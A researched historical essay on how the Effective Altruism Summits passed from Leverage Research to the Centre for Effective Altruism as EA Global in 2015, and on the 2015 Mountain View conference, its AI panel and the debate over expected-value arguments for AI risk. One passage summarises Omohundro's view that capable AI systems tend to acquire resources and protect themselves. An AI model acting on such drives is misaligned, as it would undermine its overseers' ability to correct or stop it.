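# From the Effective Altruism Summit to EA Global: the 2015 handover

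## What were the Effective Altruism Summits, and who ran them?

The Effective Altruism Summit was a conference for the effective altruism movement, held in the summers of 2013 and 2014. Leverage Research, a small research group in the San Francisco Bay Area, ran both summits. The first was a week of communal living for about 75 people. Leverage planned the second as a weekend conference for 175, with a smaller retreat attached. In 2015 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an Oxford charity, took over the series and renamed it EA Global.

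Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. In *Effective Altruism*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill calls it a project rather than a set of moral commitments, which leaves open how much anyone ought to give. The movement is distinctive in comparing problems as well as charities. For example, an effective altruist asks which malaria charity saves the most lives per dollar, but also whether to focus on malaria at all. Effective altruists call a problem at that level, such as global poverty or animal welfare, a cause area.

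### The movement in 2013

The week after the first summit, Luke Muehlhauser sorted the movement into four focus areas. He was then running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Bay Area non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He listed the areas roughly in order of size and visibility, starting with poverty reduction. Its main organisation was GiveWell, a charity evaluator that at the time recommended the Against Malaria Foundation, the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worm infections. The second area was "meta" effective altruism, Muehlhauser's label for growing the movement, training its members and working out which causes matter most.

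The third area was the far future. People in this area valued future generations about as much as the living, and because the future could hold astronomically more people than the present, they concluded that nearly all the value at stake lay there. They worked mostly on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future potential. Animal suffering came last, and Muehlhauser knew of only one organisation working on it, Effective Animal Activism.

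There were two geographic centres, the Bay Area and Oxford. *Meetup : San Francisco* (2013), a notice for a talk that June, lists GiveWell, MIRI, Leverage and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clearer thinking, on the Bay Area side. It lists 80,000 Hours, The Life You Can Save and the Future of Humanity Institute on the Oxford side.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) brought together much of the Oxford side of the movement. According to its *Our history*, it began in 2011 as an umbrella organisation for Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Issa Rice's *Timeline of effective altruism* dates the vote that decided the umbrella organisation's name to 5 December 2011. Nobody planned for "effective altruism" to become the name of the whole movement. In 2012, Giving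 What We Can incubated The Life You Can Save, and 80,000 Hours incubated Effective Animal Activism, since renamed Animal Charity Evaluators. Conferences were a minor part of the work. The first one in CEA's own chronology is Good Done Right, an academic meeting in July 2014.

Leverage Research was a much odder organisation. Geoff Anders founded it in 2011. Its own history describes it as an open research centre that hired ambitious people and let them choose their own topics (Leverage Research, 2023). Some of the staff hoped that if they learned enough about how people work, they could make themselves better researchers and so learn still more. From April 2012 they kept part of this work secret.

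Much of the early research grew out of Connection Theory, Anders's theory of human belief and action. In the comments under *Introducing Leverage Research*, an early post on the rationality blog LessWrong, Anders said that Leverage had more than twenty members and that he believed the theory was false but useful. Muehlhauser, who had posted it at Anders's request, welcomed another group working on existential risk and rationality training, but complained that Anders's work on the theory cited almost no cognitive science.

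A few technology entrepreneurs paid for most of this. In *Leverage Research*, the anonymous forum user throwaway (2018) put the group's spending from 2012 to 2016 at $2.02 million, plus $310,000 at an associated institute.

### A week in one house

The first summit ran from Sunday 30 June to Saturday 6 July 2013, according to Rice. Holly Morgan's *Effective Altruism Summit*, a diary for the blog of The Life You Can Save, describes living in a Bay Area house with 75 other effective altruists, with a second house down the road for sleeping. Steve Omohundro's *Effective Altruism Summit Talk* (2013) places the summit in Oakland. None of the accounts from that year mentions a ticket price.

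Eight organisations introduced themselves on the first day: Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, The Life You Can Save, Effective Animal Activism, CFAR, MIRI, Leverage and The High Impact Network (THINK), a network of student groups. They came from only three families. The first four came out of CEA or its member groups, CFAR had grown out of MIRI, and Leverage had founded THINK. Leverage was hosting the Oxford organisations two years before the Oxford side took over the event.

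The philosopher Peter Singer spoke by Skype that evening. His best-known argument is that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in a shallow pond should spend as much to save a life far away. Morgan noted his point that the argument holds as long as at least one charity is proven to be effective, and she thought the Against Malaria Foundation qualified. Singer also told the audience to avoid infighting.

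Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor who had funded some of the groups present, spoke in person on Monday. According to Morgan, he argued that the world gains more from inventing new technologies than from copying existing ones to new places. This was an awkward message for an audience that raised money for bed nets, a clear example of such copying. Morgan, thinking of factory farming, asked why technological progress was good at all. Thiel replied that the shift he wanted would be good for everyone, including the developing world.

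Tuesday's sessions were about effective altruism itself. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, talked about its work. Rob Wiblin, later the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, spoke on the value of research into which causes to choose, and asked the audience why it might be a mistake for 20% of effective altruists to work on that. Andrew Critch, a co-founder of CFAR, used a show of hands to decide how to divide the time in his session on evidence. About twelve people wanted Bayesian updating (the rule for revising a belief as evidence comes in), so he gave it half an hour, and gave arguments and scientific evidence fifteen minutes each. Morgan, who had slept through the introductory sessions, admired this method and wrote it down.

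CFAR had three of the seven days, Monday, Wednesday and Thursday, and taught eleven sessions. In one, the trainers took everybody to a shopping mall to practise doing uncomfortable things in public. One attendee taught a stranger chess and another offered to put the first scratch on people's new phones. Morgan spoke to about ten strangers and lost $80 to salespeople. Other sessions covered procrastination and how to build habits by rehearsing a trigger and a response for ten minutes.

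A large part of the first EA conference was a rationality workshop, which makes sense given who came. Morgan met many people there who had found effective altruism through LessWrong. In the movement's first survey, in 2014, 255 respondents (31%) said they had found it that way, more than twice as many as named a friend.

On the last day, Morgan listed her takeaways, which included optimism about the groups working together and a resolve to put more effort into preventing conflicts between people in the movement.

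### The 2014 conference and retreat

Leverage split the event in two for its second year. The summit became a weekend conference on 2 and 3 August 2014, and a smaller retreat kept the week-long format of 2013 for people who wanted longer conversations. Rice gives the retreat's dates as 27 July to 1 August, just before the conference. A copy of the announcement on the movement's forum, under the heading *Why is there an application?* (2014), gives 4 to 9 August, just after it, so the organisers seem to have changed the order.

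Most of the practical detail comes from a notice published a month before the event, *Effective Altruism Summit is One Month Away* (2014). The organisers expected 175 people in Berkeley, which would make it the movement's largest gathering to date. Full-price tickets cost $600 and subsidised discounts for anyone who could not pay that much. When one reader asked whether $600 was a lot, another answered that most business and non-profit summits easily exceed $2,000.

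The retreat was already full by then, but the conference still had places, and the organisers particularly wanted newcomers who did not yet work full-time on anything related to EA. Everyone had to apply. This puzzled some readers of *Why is there an application?*, since most conferences sell tickets until they run out. One reply attributed the requirement to limited space. The only speaker Rice names is Thiel, who was back for a second year.

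### Why Leverage ran them

Anders has said that Leverage did not consider itself an EA organisation, and he gave his reasons in an August 2018 reply to throwaway's critical post. He said that Leverage did not ask individual effective altruists for money, and that he told most of them they would do better to donate and work elsewhere. He preferred "EA-friendly" because, he said, Leverage employed many effective altruists, let its staff run EA projects and contributed to EA causes, especially movement building. His main examples were the two summits, the 2014 retreat and THINK.

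Anders also argued that building the movement was so valuable that Leverage would compare well with an average charity even if its research was worth nothing. He thought this would hold even after subtracting the good its staff could have done at other EA projects. He published no figures and left readers to make their own estimates. The result depends almost entirely on how much credit one gives a conference for what its attendees do later, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

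Recruitment was the other motive. "We definitely recruit at EA events," Anders wrote. Leverage wanted people with ambition, a dedication to reason and evidence, and an interest in improving themselves. By his account, CFAR was its largest EA competitor for them. Leverage Research later said it had worked on the movement to do good directly, to help EA grow for EA's own sake, and to find talented hires. It added that this recruiting led to substantial conflict with EA leaders who wanted to hire the same people.

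Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who ran CEA in 2018 and then joined Leverage, wrote in 2019 about why Leverage had acted alone. In the early years, she said, Leverage's staff thought that other organisations worried too much about branding and about growing too fast. Its leaders concluded that those organisations would not give movement building enough priority, so they ran conferences by themselves. Hesketh-Rowe, writing on Leverage's behalf, called this too adversarial and said that Leverage should have kept trying to talk to the other organisations.

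All of these explanations came at least four years after the events, from people with a reputation to repair. But evidence from the time supports the movement-building motive. In July 2013, Muehlhauser listed Leverage under meta effective altruism, as a group focused on growing the movement, and gave the summit as his first example.

### AI on the programme

The summits covered AI risk from the start. On 2 July 2013, the same day as Karnofsky's talk on GiveWell, the AI researcher Omohundro gave a talk titled "Positive Intelligent Technologies". He is best known for arguing that a capable system with almost any goal will have reasons to acquire resources and protect itself, because both help it achieve the goal. The talk's abstract covers these "basic rational drives" and techniques for "promoting the good and preventing the bad".

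Muehlhauser's four focus areas are weaker evidence about AI in particular. A week after the event, he presented the far future as an established part of the movement and counted MIRI among the groups that had attended. He ran MIRI, so he had good reason to include it. Still, he ranked the far future below poverty, and the area covered asteroids, climate change and nuclear war as well as AI. The hosts were not promoting AI as their own subject either. At some point between 2011 and mid-2014, Leverage Research considered artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with abilities as broad as a person's, as a research focus and dropped it as too risky.

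Six months after the first summit, Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, to discuss existential risk. Yudkowsky said that most of what he knew of Karnofsky's opinions on the subject came from the summit. In the transcript, *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), they try to identify where they disagree. Karnofsky saw little point in separating risks of extinction from other global catastrophes. He argued that economic growth on the modern scale is recent and poorly understood, and that any unprecedented disaster might end it permanently.

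Yudkowsky answered that a 90% chance of losing the long-run future is ninety times worse than a 1% chance, so the distinction matters a great deal if some risks are as high as 90%. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but thought the probabilities of extinction were all low. They disagreed about whether the future would depend on something unlike anything happening now, and Yudkowsky's example was AI that improves itself.

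The far-future side had grown a little by the second summit, in August 2014. The organisers expected people from the Future of Humanity Institute, founded in Oxford by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as well as from MIRI. Ben Landau-Taylor announced the event on 13 March 2014, according to the forum's *Leverage Research* page. He told LessWrong readers that rationality and existential risk reduction were part of the movement "more than ever". The version for the movement's own forum omitted that sentence.

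## How did the series pass from Leverage Research to CEA?

The first public sign of the handover was a fundraising appeal four months after the second summit. On 11 December, in *Effective Altruism Outreach needs your donations this Christmas!*, Niel Bowerman (2014) asked readers of the movement's forum to fund Effective Altruism Outreach (EA Outreach), a project inside CEA for growing and strengthening the movement. Its plans for 2015 included EA Global, three connected, simultaneous conferences on three continents, which he called "a reimagining of last year's EA Summit". Bowerman did not name Leverage or explain why CEA would now be running the event.

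### What the money was for

EA Outreach was due to run out of funds in January. Bowerman hoped to raise £139,000 and had an expression of interest that would cover about half, so he needed at least another £62,500. He told a reader that the size of that possible contribution was a rough estimate and that he would have no confirmation until late December or January. He also said that £15,000 on top of the existing pledges would pay for all the top priorities except an outside publicist for William MacAskill's forthcoming book. The publicist would cost roughly £19,000 more and was the first thing he would cut.

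EA Outreach was coordinating the launches of two books in 2015, MacAskill's and one by Peter Singer. Bowerman wanted the books to make effective altruism so well known that anyone hosting a media discussion of charity would feel obliged to include its point of view. He thought this unlikely, because about a million books come out every year. The typical result would be modest sales and little attention, he wrote, but the small chance of a bestseller justified the effort.

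The money would also pay for an introductory website, EffectiveAltruism.org, and for EA Ventures, a fund modelled on venture capital that would back new charities and companies. The plan also included a fellowship and an essay competition, both with 80,000 Hours.

Peter Hurford, a forum user who sent Bowerman six questions, liked many of these projects individually but thought the list looked like "everything but the kitchen sink". Bowerman answered that CEA usually tried several things in a new area and then expanded whatever worked. 80,000 Hours, for example, had been a campaign, an online app, a community and a lecture series before it settled on career advice. Another commenter, apparently a colleague, added that most of the money would go to the two books, EA Global and EA Ventures, and that two people could manage so much because they would pay professionals to do a lot of it.

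So the movement's main conference was passing to a team of two, who had at least five other projects and about a month's money.

### Bowerman, Vaughan and Alterman

Bowerman had already led outreach for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, and had managed CEA's contacts with VIPs. At EA Outreach he raised the money and coordinated the marketing of both books. He left EA Global to Kerry Vaughan, who ran the side of the project aimed at the movement itself and who, by Bowerman's account, was asking half a dozen people a day for advice. Vaughan worked at CEA from 2014 to 2019, according to *Kerry Vaughan*, a staff biography. He had a doctorate in philosophy, had played poker professionally, and had then run the technology department of a $1.5 billion foundation.

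Surviving copies of the comment thread omit most of the names, but one copy keeps Bowerman's name on his replies. He twice told readers that Vaughan would answer some of their questions. Soon afterwards someone, almost certainly Vaughan, answered some as the organiser of EA Global and mentioned "Niel and I" as the two people working on outreach full time.

The third person, Tyler Alterman, worked at Leverage. Bowerman described him as the only other person he knew of who was marketing effective altruism full time, and said they worked so closely that he "practically feels like part of the team". Vaughan credited him with some success in interesting donors from outside the movement in EA Ventures. One commenter assumed that Alterman was in charge of EA Global. If Bowerman was right that Vaughan was leading it, this was wrong in December 2014, but it soon became a reasonable description. Alterman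 announced the new EffectiveAltruism.org on the forum in February 2015. In July, he announced the programme for the Oxford conference in *New EA Global* (Alterman, 2015), and while the conferences were under way he signed a message to a prospective donor as "EAG President".

CEA owned the new series, but one of its most visible organisers had come from the group that ran the old one, so the separation between the two looks less complete than the appeal suggested.

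### Three conferences at once

The original plan was to hold all three conferences on one weekend. The day after the appeal, a reader whom Vaughan addressed as Brian asked why. He thought separate dates would produce more discussion in total by giving people time to hear about the events they had missed without being overloaded.

Bowerman found this interesting and said he wanted to think about it. He recalled that the main reasons for a single date were to build a sense of community and excitement and to show how far the movement had spread. It might also help with the press, since journalists could cover the conferences before and after, especially if they fell near one of the book launches. He conceded that these benefits were hard to define.

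Vaughan replied about two hours later with more specific reasons. He said organisers could stream each conference to the others and let people put questions to speakers through Twitter, so that everyone felt part of one community. While coming up with the idea, he said, he had also noticed that outsiders were impressed as soon as they heard about simultaneous events around the world, and he thought publicity mattered a good deal for an event meant to attract newcomers. Finally, he preferred to finish everything in a weekend because a series of conferences would occupy the team for longer, and staff attention was one of its scarcest resources. He said he was not confident in the plan and would be happy for someone to talk him out of it.

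Time differences weakened the streaming argument for simultaneous conferences. EA Outreach was already talking to Australian effective altruists about hosting one of the conferences, and 9 a.m. in California in August is 5 p.m. in Oxford and 2 a.m. the next day in Melbourne. Audiences in those three places could not have shared much of a day. Recordings would have served most of them just as well, without requiring the events to be simultaneous.

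### A month instead of a weekend

In a 2015 "save the date" post on the forum, the organisers announced three conferences instead of a single weekend. They described the series as "this year's Effective Altruism Summit", which they were "now calling Effective Altruism Global". The first conference would run from 31 July to 2 August at the Googleplex, Google's headquarters in Mountain View. The second would be in Melbourne on 14 to 16 August, at a venue still to be announced, and the third at Oxford University's Saïd Business School on 28 to 30 August.

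Bowerman had already used the name EA Global in December, although this post is sometimes the easiest place to date the renaming. In December EA Global was described as a CEA project that reimagined an earlier summit run by another organiser, whereas this post described it as that year's summit under a new name. The new description made the series sound continuous and left out the change of organiser.

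The organisers said they were holding three events because the movement was spreading quickly around the world, but they didn't explain why they had moved them apart, and nobody involved seems to have published a reason since. Brian's objection may have persuaded them, as the new schedule left nearly two weeks between conferences. They now promoted the gaps as a chance for people with the time and money to attend more than one event, which had been impossible under the first plan, and said the content and participants would differ. The reason could just as easily have been practical, such as the availability of venues and speakers, or the convenience of having the same few organisers at every event.

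The new dates caused problems, and Vaughan had predicted the main one. When Alterman wrote to the prospective donor that summer, he apologised for replying slowly, explaining that the team was very busy running three conferences. A reader of the announcement also pointed out that the Mountain View weekend coincided with the National Animal Rights Conference, and was sad about this because animal activism was supposed to be one of the movement's four main causes. Another reader asked whether people on other continents could take part online.

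### Doubts about the new arrangement

Hurford worried most that CEA might become "a single point of failure for the movement". He accepted that CEA was well placed to run these projects, but asked whether it should make more of them independent, or put some on hold and use EA Ventures to pay other people to do them.

Bowerman agreed with much of this. He wrote that CEA was becoming more central and was preparing to reform itself into more of an incubator, which would start projects and let them leave more easily. It had already spun off Animal Charity Evaluators and The Life You Can Save. But he did not want EA Ventures to take over CEA's work, because a new project needed more than a grant. CEA also supplied offices, bookkeeping, legal help and charitable status. Hurford said this sounded good to him.

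Another commenter, writing as a member of CEA, denied that the problem was getting worse. The commenter said that a smaller share than ever of the people working on effective altruism were at CEA, since GiveWell had grown faster, and that CEA's projects were unlikely to collapse all at once. But staff numbers don't answer Hurford's question about dependence, because a movement with one big annual conference depends on whoever runs it, however many people GiveWell employs. CEA later changed its structure in the opposite direction from the promised reform, merging four of its five teams, including EA Outreach, under a single management.

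A reader commenting on *Effective Altruism Outreach needs your donations this Christmas!* observed that CEA seemed to be "taking over the EA Summit" from Leverage, which might be an example of the danger. The reader added that the move made sense if the event would not have happened otherwise. This condition matters because CEA was rescuing the series if Leverage had finished with conferences, but the movement was losing an independent organiser if Leverage would have run a third summit. Neither Bowerman nor Vaughan replied, and whether Leverage had plans for 2015 is still unclear.

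One commenter raised a more practical doubt, about labour. They understood that the earlier summits had needed "a fairly large push from Leverage", and guessed that Alterman could call on some of the same resources but not all, since Geoff Anders was no longer in charge. Lower prices might also make the events bigger and harder to run, especially for people without Leverage's experience.

Vaughan acknowledged that the plan was so ambitious that it might fail. He intended to hire an event planner for the logistics so that he could focus on strategy and marketing, and he had cut back some parts of the events so that fewer things could go wrong. He was also regularly consulting "Nevin and Cathleen" and benefiting from their experience. He gave no surnames or employer, but he was answering a question about Leverage's expertise, so he must have meant people who had worked on the earlier summits.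 Leverage's knowledge was therefore reaching the new organisers through informal advice four months after the 2014 event.

Bowerman's greatest fear for EA Global was that people would not come and that it would make a major loss. He promised to market it hard, and said that one reason for having several locations was to shorten people's journeys. By July the organisers had also cut the price by $200 from the previous year and were offering extensive financial aid. Alterman's policy was to help anyone who had earned a place and had a good reason for needing the money. That summer he was still looking for $25,000 to do this at Oxford. Lower prices and generous aid are a sensible way to attract people, but they make a loss somewhat more likely unless donors cover the difference.

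The commenter who had asked about labour also worried that holding several events under the same name, some of them less closely supervised, would create more chances for "something weird" to happen, which could hurt the movement's reputation. The commenter thought this had been a decent risk even at the 2014 summit.

Vaughan replied that more locations made a mishap more likely but reduced the total risk to the brand. In 2014 a mishap would have happened at the movement's only gathering of the year, whereas the organisers could plausibly call a mishap at one of several conferences an isolated incident. He also said he was vetting the people who would run each event and that he would supervise anything that might harm the brand.

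The vetting is more convincing than the argument. If each conference is as likely to go wrong as the single summit was, three conferences will produce three times as many mishaps on average, so the expected damage falls only if each mishap does less than a third of the harm it would have done at the summit. That seems optimistic, because it requires outsiders to know about the other two conferences and to care that they went well. A journalist writing about the one that went wrong has little reason to mention the others. The plan to present all three as a single global event would have made it even harder to treat one as an exception.

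### Leverage's version

By the following winter, ownership of the series was settled, at least in public. EA Outreach called itself the team behind EA Global in its next appeal, *Effective Altruism Outreach Winter Fundraiser*.

Anders first gave his version in August 2018, in the comments under *Leverage Research*. A reader had asked what Leverage had ever done to build the movement. In a list of replies, Anders wrote that Leverage had "handed off the EA Summit series to CEA", which renamed it EA Global, and had "helped out operationally with EA Global 2015". A year later Hesketh-Rowe also wrote, from second-hand knowledge, that Leverage had handed over the conferences.

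"Handed off" implies a willing transfer, while "taking over", the phrase a reader used in 2014, could describe a less friendly one. Anders had a motive to choose the more generous wording, but the evidence from 2014 mostly supports him. Alterman was working with EA Outreach before the appeal went out, and Vaughan was getting regular advice from people who knew the summits. It would be odd for Leverage to allow this if it was fighting to keep the event. It is harder to judge how much Leverage helped in 2015, since Anders did not say how many staff were involved or what they did.

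Nobody has said publicly who proposed the transfer. Vaughan's remark about coming up with the idea refers to simultaneous conferences, not to taking the series from Leverage. The two sides probably agreed to the transfer between the second summit and the appeal. There is no public record of any terms, such as a payment, a share of the mailing list or a promise not to compete. If there were terms, they did not end the use of the old name. When Anders wrote his list in 2018, he was about to give a talk at an event called the EA Summit.

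## What happened at Mountain View, and why did AI dominate the coverage?

The first EA Global conference ran from Friday 31 July to Sunday 2 August 2015 at Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View. The programme covered much more than AI, but two news articles the day after it ended named Elon Musk in their headlines, and the best-known account of the weekend, by the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews, was largely a complaint about AI.

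### The programme

Matthews opened Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) with Cat Lavigne, one of the organisers, telling attendees that everyone in the room was trying to work out how to save the world. William MacAskill gave the opening talk, on the history and virtues of effective altruism and why it matters. Kerry Vaughan spoke about what the movement could become and the "existential risks" it faced.

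Nick Cooney was one of several speakers on animals. Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving towards education, development and renewable energy, had a featured slot just before the AI panel. Viktoriya Krakovna and Anthony Aguirre also spoke, according to the *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) of the Future of Life Institute, which they helped found. The institute is a Boston non-profit that had recently become a major funder of AI safety research.

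Jeff Kaufman, who was known for "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary), argued for focusing on global poverty. He was a late substitute and had expected to sit on a panel. About two hours beforehand, he learned he was giving a talk, so he skipped lunch to write one. He later published a text version, *Why Global Poverty?* (2015), and warned that it was probably closer to what he thought than to what he had said.

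Kaufman started with prices. Britain's National Health Service would pay up to about $50,000 per extra year of healthy life, and the US Environmental Protection Agency thought it worth spending up to $9.1 million to prevent one death. GiveWell's very rough estimates were $2,300 per life saved with bed nets and $75 per healthy year with deworming pills. On those figures, $9.1 million spent on bed nets would save about 4,000 lives. Kaufman found the low prices embarrassing because they meant nobody had yet bothered to cover the cost.

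Kaufman then compared poverty with the main competing causes. He thought asteroids were a real danger, but governments understood them reasonably well and already funded the work. AI risk was far more neglected, which counted in its favour, but he could not see how anyone working on it would know whether they were making progress. A poverty charity can run experiments, or give people cash and let them decide how to spend it. Researchers who prove theorems to make a future AI safe may pick the wrong ones and still impress other mathematicians. If that happens, he said, "Everything will still seem like it's going well."

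He thought the choice between people and animals depended on how much one valued each, and he valued people much more. He was willing to spend half his effort on growing the movement, but not all of it, because he doubted that a movement built entirely for growth could ever switch to helping people.

### The panel

The AI panel on Saturday 1 August was about the relationship between effective altruism, "astronomical stakes" and artificial intelligence. Musk, who ran SpaceX and Tesla, appeared with Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Nate Soares, who had just succeeded Luke Muehlhauser as head of MIRI. A photograph in MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) shows a fifth person on stage, the AI safety researcher Daniel Dewey, who was almost certainly the moderator.

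The moderator had asked readers of the movement's forum for questions in advance. They asked whether AI safety was shorter of money or researchers, and whether governments should already be coordinating. One suggested slowing down the chip industry, perhaps by having Musk hire its researchers to work on batteries or rockets. Another asked why there was so little discussion of regulating, delaying or stopping AI development.

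Matthews called the panel the "most hyped event" of the conference, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015). The panellists' arguments are harder to establish. Russell said that AI research should be about "building intelligent systems that benefit the human race". According to one headline, Musk's message was that AI is going to happen, so we should prepare for it. That autumn, a forum user called Xerxes asked twice where to find the video.

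Bostrom's best-remembered remark was that people had a "low" probability, as opposed to a medium or high one, of making a difference to AI risk. Matthews and others apparently took him to mean that the whole cause was a long shot. When MIRI asked him afterwards, Bostrom said he had meant that any one person in the audience was very unlikely to save the world from an AI catastrophe, not that a catastrophe was very unlikely. He compared working on AI risk to volunteering for a presidential campaign.

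Soares's remarks are harder to trace, but MIRI published its position four weeks later. MIRI thought a disaster from misaligned AI (a system whose goals conflict with people's) was highly probable if AI research continued on its current path, and much less likely if researchers worked on the problem. It would have worked on something else if it had thought the danger unlikely.

Musk had recently funded AI safety research. On 1 July, the Future of Life Institute announced about $7 million in AI safety grants for 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Musk had pledged $10 million after leading AI researchers signed an open letter on safety that January (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Open Philanthropy, an offshoot of GiveWell that advises on large grants, contributed $1,186,000 of the total, which leaves roughly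 $5.8 million from Musk.

The winners included a project at MIRI, work at Berkeley and Oxford on teaching AI systems what people prefer, and a new Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy, so every panellist except Musk came from an institution that had just won money from a programme he mostly paid for. A commenter in the forum's *July Open Thread* was already calling Musk the conference's keynote speaker.

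### The calculation Matthews heard

Matthews credited the movement with saving lives and admired its work on factory farming. But several attendees had told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" next to the risk of extinction, and his article, published on 10 August, attacked their reasoning. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Scott Alexander's reply on his blog Slate Star Codex, quotes the relevant passages at length.

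The reasoning begins with an estimate of Bostrom's. If people learn to travel between the stars and to run human minds on computers, the future could hold 10^52 lives of a hundred years each (a 1 followed by 52 zeros). The expected number of lives a project saves is the number at stake multiplied by the amount by which the project lowers the chance of losing them. Matthews imagined that $1,000 given to MIRI might lower the risk of extinction by 10^-17, or one in a hundred thousand trillion. The result would be:

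10^52 × 10^-17 = 10^35 expected lives

Fewer than 10^10 people were alive in 2015, so by this calculation the donation does far more good than saving all of them, and no poverty programme can do as much. To allow for error, Bostrom gave the estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, but that divides the expected benefit by only 100, which makes little difference to the comparison.

Matthews first objected that the probabilities were made up. The donation might lower the risk by 10^-17, or by something more like 10^-66, in which case the donation would save less than a trillionth of a life. He did not believe anyone understood AI well enough to know which, and he thought the argument failed unless someone did.

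His other objection was that the same logic would justify almost anything. In a passage reposted in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), he imagines a wizard who says that humanity will go extinct unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. If you think there is a 0.00000000000000001% chance that he is right, multiplying that chance by 10^52 lives still gives about 10^33 expected lives, so by this logic you should pay. (Matthews wrote 10^32, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) Philosophers call this problem Pascal's Mugging.

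These objections are in tension. At GiveWell's price for bed nets, $1,000 saves about 0.4 lives. A $1,000 donation to MIRI would save more lives in expectation if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 4 in 10^53. Almost any guess is higher than that, so the argument requires much less precision than Matthews claimed. But an argument that works for almost any guess also works for the wizard, which is a good reason not to trust it.

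Matthews also suspected that the work might defeat its own purpose, since the obvious way to make AI safer was to do more AI research, which might bring the disaster closer. This is a more serious problem for the calculation. When 10^52 lives are at stake, a tiny chance of making things worse cancels an equal chance of making them better, so a donor has to know which is more likely, and the number of lives doesn't help determine that.

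### Who was in the room

Matthews described the movement as "very white, very male, and dominated by tech industry workers". He thought its ideas increasingly reflected its members' class position and interests. He wrote that, at the risk of overgeneralising, the computer science majors had convinced each other that computer science research was the best way to save the world.

Matthews was also wary of charities that exist to promote other charities. If the movement took this too far, he thought, it would become very good at expanding itself but not necessarily good at helping people. Kaufman had given the conference much the same warning. Matthews did find some signs of hope, including the Humane League's use of effective altruist principles to win better treatment for farm animals.

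In *A Response to Matthews on AI Risk*, Ryan Carey replied to the charge of self-interest. He complained that critics would dismiss people worried about AI as uninformed if they were not computer scientists and as self-serving if they were. He pointed out that Bostrom had started as a philosopher, and that Russell had come to the issue after a career in ordinary AI research. These points are fair, and an argument is no weaker for being convenient to the people who make it. But Matthews was describing a crowd, and a crowd's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks when most of its members share a profession.

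### The replies

Alexander focused on 10^-66, Matthews's figure for the chance of a useful donation. To show how small it is, he described a researcher who, in a single second, is swept up by a tornado, struck by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists. The researcher has also won the lottery twice in a row, and a newspaper reporting that Trump and Sanders have tied for the presidency lands on his face. Alexander put the odds of all this at 10^-65, ten times higher than Matthews's figure. He argued that people who add zeros until they get the answer they wanted had abandoned the founding idea of effective altruism, which is to take the arithmetic seriously when its conclusions are strange.

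This deals with Matthews's first objection but not the one about the wizard. Alexander conceded that the argument from tiny probabilities was philosophically shaky, but said the AI risk movement neither depended on it nor used it much. Carey and MIRI agreed. MIRI's researchers had coined the name "Pascal's Mugging" for a kind of reasoning they rejected.

Matthews had reported an argument that attendees made to him, but MIRI, the leading AI risk organisation, did not rely on it. MIRI argued that the danger was large and that work now could reduce it. Carey added that AI researchers' median estimate put even odds on human-level AI somewhere between 2035 and 2050. He also borrowed Rob Wiblin's comparison with volunteering on a US presidential campaign, which people don't call irrational even though Wiblin estimated that a volunteer has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging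 the result.

The comparison with election volunteering works well for the size of the probabilities, but it is weaker on how they are estimated. Past elections give some idea of how much a volunteer can achieve, whereas nobody had seen a superintelligent AI made safe. Kaufman raised this objection when the argument was first made, and the replies to Matthews answer it less well than they answer Matthews's own arguments. MIRI compared its work to paying into a child's college fund a little at a time, but parents can check the fund's balance, and MIRI had no similar way to measure its progress.

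Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at CEA also replied on the forum, in their own names. They recommended the article and said effective altruists should take it seriously. They pointed out that GiveWell, Giving What We Can and The Life You Can Save all still worked mainly on poverty, and that Fuller had spoken just before the panel. They also pointed out that people focused on AI were a minority in the movement, but gave no figures.

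They sided with Matthews on the "rounding error" remark. Dismissing the suffering of people in poverty was "not defensible", they wrote, even for someone who cared mostly about the distant future, because healthier and better-educated people make the world permanently richer and more peaceful. They accepted that his charge of self-congratulation had some truth in it and said that CEA had a full-time staff member working on inclusivity. They concluded that effective altruism "remains a big tent".

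Kaufman, who favored poverty work, defended AI safety's place in the movement. In *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015), published two weeks after the conference, he said that advocates of AI safety were wrong, but not obviously wrong, and that trying to drive them out would do harm. He argued that most people who gave to AI safety would otherwise have spent the money on themselves, so their donations took little from bed nets. He offered no data for this claim, which is plausible for people who found the movement through AI but less so for those who arrived wanting to fight poverty and changed their minds at a conference.

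### Complaints from animal advocates

Animal advocates also had complaints about the food, besides the clash with the National Animal Rights Conference. That autumn, a forum commenter wrote that the organisers had promised a vegan event until the day before it began, but then offered some meat. According to the commenter, some animal advocates felt snubbed or decided that effective altruism supported their cause only in words, and there were rumours that a few newcomers had left the movement.

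The commenter had attended the 2014 summit but did not claim to have been at Mountain View, and was partly passing on what others had said. They thought the event did more good than harm overall. Charity Science, a fundraising group, had made at least one hire through it and had probably found new funding. But the commenter thought poor execution had wasted much of the enthusiasm built up beforehand, and knew of no evaluation of the conference's results.

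### Did the organisers favour AI?

In 2017 the blogger Benjamin Hoffman wrote that the movement's leaders tended to focus privately on things like AI risk, and gave the featured event at Mountain View as an example. As he remembered it, the organisers had scheduled nothing else at that time so that everyone could go. He did not think this was necessarily a bad choice.

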